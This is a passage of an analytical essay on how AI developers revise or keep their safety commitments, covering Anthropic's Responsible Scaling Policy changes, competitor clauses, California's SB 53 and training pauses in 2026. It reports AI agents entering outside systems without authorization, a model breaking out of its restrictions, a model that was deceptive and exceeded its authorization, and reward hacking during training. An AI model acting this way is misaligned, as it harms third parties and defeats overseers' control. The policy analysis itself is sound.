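2. It puts the required safeguards in place, or temporary measures that give the same assurance.
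3. If it can do neither, it takes the model out of use or, if the problem is security, deletes the files that contain it.
4. It trains nothing equally capable in the meantime. In the policy's words, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

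In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model had crossed the first threshold, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Because these were ready, it did not need to pause. But it had not yet defined the ASL-4 or stronger safeguards that it expected the higher thresholds to require. Those thresholds covered models that could substantially help a state's weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research.

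### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for the most capable models are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic must then do at least as well. Neither promise applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to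 prepare for, and it is also when pausing would hurt the company most.

Anthropic removed the commitment rather than use the exception in the old footnote, which would have meant declaring that a rival was creating a serious risk. It wrote at the time that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen".

The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. These promises are easier to check than a conditional pause, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. According to Anthropic's change log, the company had met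 two of its goals by 2 April. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention.

Under both versions, the board approves policy changes after consulting the trust. Formal oversight of the chief executive therefore did not prevent this retreat, and would be unlikely to if the directors agreed with it.

### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in how people judge the change. Even so, his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the change more candidly than companies usually do.

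He argues that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of the policy, which was meant to make it embarrassing for a company to miss its own safety targets. He thinks this worked for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Blocking them required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would have done it less well without a public target. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not.

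The higher safety levels did not work as targets because nobody saw how to reach them. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The safeguards would then probably have to prevent theft by state-backed attackers, and the research organization RAND considered its own top level of security "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could have such safeguards in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

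He also thought the promise was distorting the tests that were supposed to trigger it. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could badly damage the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky also did not expect a pause to persuade anyone else. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects future models to spend a long time in this state of uncertainty. A company that paused during it might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some competitors not far behind would see an opportunity.

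Anthropic (2026) gave similar reasons in its announcement: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

### The critics' case

A promise to stop is valuable because it holds when stopping is inconvenient. For 29 months, Anthropic could cite its promise when it recruited researchers or spoke to governments, and it dropped the promise before the policy required a pause. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment, to which people should "absolutely hold Anthropic accountable". If employees did say this, the company benefited from the misunderstanding and had more than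 two years to correct it.

Critics can also argue that the reasons for the change were foreseeable. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, and Karnofsky himself writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said he had never had faith in the policy and that people should learn from having been wrong about it. A reader replied that they would gladly do so if shown where he had said this beforehand (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

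Removing the consequence of crossing a threshold relieves the pressure on Anthropic's tests, but it also removes much of the reason for having a threshold. Anthropic could instead have tried to relieve the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed one. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, wants AI standards to work more like accounting standards, which an independent body writes and a regulator oversees.

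Karnofsky's argument about unreachable safeguards seems to me a convincing explanation of why Anthropic would not have kept its promise, but a weaker defense of having made it. He writes that he does not believe any frontier developer would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the old promise was already empty in the case that mattered most, and Anthropic's revision admitted this instead of leaving the promise to be broken later. That was more honest than keeping the promise in place, although people who had relied on it still lost it.

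### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers had already made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did, Google DeepMind in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI in its April revision of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

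Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Suppose three developers each promise to be slightly safer than the least careful of the others. If one drops a safeguard, the other two may drop it too without breaking their promises.

The table sets out the main changes in date order.

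| Developer and date | Earlier commitment | New commitment | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | Put development or release on hold, or take extra precautions, if safeguards are not ready | Treat some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and possibly adopt them only if others do | These safeguards do much less good if only some developers use them |
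| Anthropic, 31 March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | Thresholds do not fall naturally into separate levels |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Release highly capable models with sufficient safeguards, and possibly relax these if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Such a release would already have raised the risk to the world |
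| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Exclude only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from its ASL-3 security standard | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | The dangers in question depend little on theft by employees |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Pause training until the required safeguards are in place | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful set the pace |

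### How close each promise was to taking effect

A buyback plan that a company never carries out remains officially in place, and investors may keep giving the company credit for it. Openly revising a commitment ends that credit on a specific date. According to the public record, Anthropic's old policy never required it to pause, so it never failed to do so, and there is no decoupling under the formula. Judging whether that result is too generous requires checking the dates.

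The timing of version 3.0 is ambiguous because the promise to pause was not about to take effect, but was not safely remote either. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, only required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The thresholds that might have forced a pause were further off, perhaps by as much as two years. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Karnofsky said that waiting until the last possible moment would send a worse signal, and that this moment could come fairly soon.

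Anthropic made its smaller revisions much closer to when they would have mattered. In 2023, it promised to define its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It dropped the related promise about tests on 31 March 2025. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3 while ASL-4 was still undefined.

Anthropic changed the security standard eight days before it activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. The new version no longer covered some insiders, including employees with continuing access to the systems that run the models, who are among the people best placed to steal one. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to involve users who got around a model's restrictions than an employee who stole the model. That argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky later wrote that protecting the models from such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. If so, a strict reading of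 the old standard would have forced Anthropic to delay its new model or rely on temporary measures. This is the best example of a developer loosening a requirement just before having to meet it, and it drew far less attention than version 3.0.

OpenAI was close to its threshold too, reporting in February 2025 that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It revised its framework in April, and in July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology. OpenAI did not need the clause about rivals and released the agent with extra safeguards, which might also have satisfied the old rule. A few months after revising its own framework, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for help with hacking but had not reached the critical level.

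The timing alone does not prove evasion. A company learns most about a requirement when it tries to meet it, so even honest corrections will tend to come shortly before a deadline. The direction of the changes gives some further evidence. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. But in April 2026 it made the policy stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

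Later changes to definitions may matter more than either of these. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) narrows the threshold for automated research. A model would not cross it through faster progress if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress steady. It could still cross by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable", and both remaining promises to delay apply only to those models.

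In May, Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team. Now it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that could significantly help such a team but not replace a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Regardless of the wording, crossing the threshold no longer requires a pause. Assessing whether Anthropic keeps its promises requires tracking changes to these definitions as well.

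### Imitation or competition

In the buyback study, companies delivered less when they shared directors with companies that had decoupled. The order of events among AI developers is consistent with a similar influence. Google DeepMind added its clause in February 2025, OpenAI added one ten weeks later, and Anthropic withdrew its promise the following year. Anthropic's split between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry also resembles Google DeepMind's. Karnofsky had been pushing for Anthropic's change for about a year before it came, so he started at roughly the time Google DeepMind's version appeared. Google also owns part of Anthropic.

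These are weak clues. Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic's announcement cites a rival's revised policy as a reason. The announcement mentions OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but as companies that adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. If Anthropic copied their retreat, it didn't cite them as a precedent, although doing so would have been useful.

A common source explains the similarity at least as well. In September 2023 METR suggested that developers could continue scaling if others were scaling dangerously and they had exhausted other ways to prevent it, but they were supposed to tell employees, the board and the authorities that their own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, says that Anthropic's policy always contained such language. In this case the exception spread through a person and an advisory organization rather than a shared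 director. Its designers considered it responsible, but not every version that developers adopted included METR's demand for a public alarm.

The other explanation, which Anthropic gave, is competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. If developers respond to competition, they would loosen their policies when a promise becomes burdensome and rivals are close, whether or not anyone else has done so first. If they imitate one another, even a developer far from any threshold would loosen its policy soon after a rival does, perhaps in similar words. The developers discussed here were all approaching thresholds of some kind, which favors the competition explanation. Imitating a rival may have made the change less embarrassing and so easier, but no public evidence shows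 that it did.

Smaller developers would provide a better test. Karnofsky hopes other companies will adopt policies like version 3.0, and Gallagher fears they will. If a developer with much weaker models now drops a promise to pause and cites Anthropic, competition at the capability threshold cannot be the reason.

### California's SB 53

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than criticism. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties for decoupling. Developers can still revise their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

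The law may already have led Anthropic to promise less in the document that binds it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the Responsible Scaling Policy should stay focused on its most important measures, so the company addresses legal requirements in separate documents. As a result, Anthropic's most detailed promises remain voluntary.

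The penalties are small for companies of this size. When Gallagher wrote in spring 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation equaled about 26 minutes of revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not fully put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,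 both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

The Midas Project made similar complaints about two other developers. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first said that the tests of the older model applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. In August 2025, xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said that the limit was not meant for coding models.

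All three companies left their policies in place and argued that the promise did not cover the model in question, or covered it less strictly than critics thought. OpenAI had given the senators a similar answer about its computing power. This response resembles an unfulfilled buyback plan more than anything in version 3.0 does, because the company keeps the credit for a promise while deciding when it applies. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before the model is released.

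## Cases in which developers paused or withheld models

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and withheld a finished one, while Anthropic stopped some of its training and delayed work on its next model. OpenAI also slowed development of GPT-6 Astra, and this was the only one of these steps that a written policy clearly required. A study of broken promises would leave out these cases. Most of them followed incidents in which AI agents acted on other organizations' systems without authorization, so they also help test whether prior scrutiny makes developers more careful.

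### OpenAI's training pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers where the models could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

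Astra had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI found early evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The two-week pause seems to have been a fresh decision. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, dates it to July, before OpenAI announced its concern about Astra. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

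The large training run restarted on 28 August, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI released the model (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The condition in the framework had arisen once and OpenAI had held back once, so it gets a perfect score under the formula for conditional promises. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. It also had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

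OpenAI's evidence that Astra was ready included tests modeled on the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did. However, in AISI's simulation, published later that month, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise far more often than Sol. The two tests used different tasks, so AISI's result does not prove OpenAI wrong, but it suggests that the choice of test can determine when a pause ends.

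OpenAI's next pause began around 20 September, after a research model got past its restrictions. This pause was broader in that it covered OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models as well as their training. Customers apparently kept their access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

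No known written pledge required this pause. OpenAI said only that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorization. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involves a trade-off. Her explanation sounds more like a judgment by OpenAI's leaders than the application of a published threshold.

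OpenAI gave no new release date when it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so it went about two months without a new flagship. AISI tested GPT-6.2's hacking ability, but that test does not show whether the model met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed.

Because OpenAI gave up an expected product just before its developer conference, the decision is more informative about its commitment to safety than publishing a safety framework. However, customers do not want a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to hold the model back even if it cared little about safety.

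Anthropic also has an unreleased model, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. That alone does not make it a comparable case, because developers also keep models internal when they are experimental or too expensive to run.

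### Anthropic's pauses

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused for several weeks the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments used to train its unreleased models, while it built a monitor to block attempts to escape them. These environments are collections of practice tasks with rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, while some environments were waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. In February, Anthropic had dropped its broader promise to pause, and its remaining conditional promises depended on its competitors' position, so they do not seem to have required this pause.

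The same post disclosed two earlier interruptions. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

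Anthropic's longest delay was to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently held back public releases.

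Amodei's explanation, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), is that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security. The delay is consistent with his promise on 19 November, the day Anthropic listed, to take as long as necessary. But the delay also dates from November, so Anthropic may already have decided on it when he made that promise.

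| Step | Duration | What continued | Required by a written policy? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller-scale training, other research, customer products | Apparently not | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI slowed Astra | Announced 7 August, released 3 September | Some training under stricter controls | Yes | Released |
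| OpenAI paused frontier training and internal use | 11 days | Customers' access, apparently | None known | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Access to the earlier Astra | None known | GPT-6.2 Astra released |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk environments | None known | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | None known | Still delayed |

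### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. This figure is separate from the 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023, although OpenAI could perhaps count some of this monitoring toward that promise under the broad description that Jason Kwon gave the senators.

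Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would lose nearly half its lead over a rival three months behind. METR estimated that the company was also improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year. At that rate, six weeks of lost work would equal about 12 weeks of work a year earlier, although Anthropic lost less because its other research continued.

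Both developers' smaller steps also used staff time. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new product features. By late November, it had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

Investors did not seem to mind the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had fallen below the offer price the week before, and a single day's rise could have had other causes. As with buyback announcements, a good reception is also weak evidence of whether the company will follow through.

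### What outsiders could confirm

No outsider is known to have confirmed that any of the training pauses happened as described. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, but being told of the plan does not confirm that training had stopped.

METR reviewed the agents' behavior in the July attack, and OpenAI let it publish the review. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning a similar review of its own incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI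 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also waited until 23 October to announce that it had resumed training on 1 October, so the public could not have known for those three weeks that the pause was over. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. METR's team inside Anthropic may be able to verify the November delay.

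### The order of events

The table separates incidents and outside attention from the developers' actions to test the effect of scrutiny. Several dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or outside attention | Developer's action |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Anthropic discards three days of training |
| April | Anthropic's models first enter an outside system without authorization, unnoticed | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments |
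| May | Google's model enters three companies' systems | |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which detects an intrusion | OpenAI discloses its role on 21 July and pauses training |
| 23 July | | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests |
| 30 July | News of a letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees | Anthropic discloses incidents at three organizations |
| 5 August | | Meta discloses an incident |
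| 7 August | | OpenAI slows Astra |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces its two-week pause |
| 31 August | | Anthropic announces its own pause and the earlier interruptions |
| 18 September | The Wall Street Journal has asked Google about incidents | Google discloses them |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets past its restrictions | OpenAI's next pause begins, by its own count |
| 25 September | News that OpenAI's agents acted unexpectedly on government websites | OpenAI announces the pause |
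| 28 September | | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 November | | Anthropic announces its pretraining delay |

Scrutiny was low under the coding rule for Anthropic's February and April interruptions because no one outside the company had yet examined the training environments involved. It was also low when Anthropic failed to detect its models' first unauthorized access. In a letter, the office of U.S. Representative Casar pointed out that this incident went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic agrees that the disclosure prompted the review. Attention to OpenAI apparently led Anthropic to look for the same problem, although Anthropic might also have acted because it had just learned of a new danger.

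The employees' letter cannot explain Anthropic's summer pause, because it cites the company's 31 August post announcing that pause. It probably also came too late to start OpenAI's first pause. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, a newsletter item from The AI Daily Brief (2026), describes the letter as a request for the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Amodei signed the letter. Critics objected that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

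The September pause is harder to date. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after it disclosed the incidents involving government websites, which would support the explanation that scrutiny led to the pause. But OpenAI's count of 11 days puts the start on 20 September, five days before that disclosure. OpenAI may have stopped some work then and widened the pause later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months, so OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny even on the earlier date.

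Google and Meta had drawn less attention over their agents than OpenAI had. Meta nevertheless disclosed its incident within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Google disclosed incidents from May only in September, after a reporter asked. It may have known about them since May and kept quiet for about four months, or it may have found out only in September because its monitoring was poor. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either company interrupted its training, because a quiet pause looks the same from outside as continued training.

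### Three explanations for the pauses

A developer that pauses only because of scrutiny should rarely pause before any publicity. One that fears direct harm, including legal claims from the organizations its agents affected, should pause when it learns of an incident, whether or not the public knows. It should mainly pause the activity that caused the problem. A sincerely committed developer should also sometimes accept a costly delay without any publicity or incident.

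Anthropic's interruptions in February and April suggest that scrutiny alone does not explain why developers pause, but they are weak evidence of sincere commitment. Anthropic described them only after its incidents, when it had a reason to look careful. They also served a commercial purpose, since a model that games its rewards is less useful to customers, and losing three days of training costs little. OpenAI wrote in July about a new model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions and said it had addressed the problems it observed. Both accounts show that developers sometimes act on problems they find themselves, but they do not establish that either company made a long or expensive pause before any publicity.

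Fear of direct harm fits the pauses from July to September better. Both companies restricted training and testing in which agents could affect outside systems, and resumed most of that work after adding controls. OpenAI also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and a company worried about harm or liability would have good reason to do so. Leaving customer products unrestricted fits this explanation too, although it also protected revenue.

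Scrutiny may still have affected how long the pauses lasted and what the companies said about them. OpenAI's new rules require staff to stop an activity if they cannot rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. This rule could make future pauses less dependent on a chief executive's judgment, but OpenAI published it while the press was already covering its failures. After July, nearly every decision at OpenAI and Anthropic came under high scrutiny, so their later pauses provide little basis for comparison.

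The November delay is the case most likely to reflect sincere commitment, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused it. Yet he announced it in an essay proposing laws that would also slow Anthropic's competitors. In the same essay, he introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, but recommended waits of 60 to 90 days. This is not decoupling, because Anthropic never promised the longer wait, but it suggests a limit to how much the company would slow down unless its competitors did too.

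In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for shared limits, proposing that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that his essay did not announce any agreement or rule. Proposing a limit that takes effect only if rivals join requires little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than Anthropic's delay.

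Anthropic has said it will extend that delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The decision will be more informative if METR's team can compare the security and alignment work with the standard Anthropic set before the delay.
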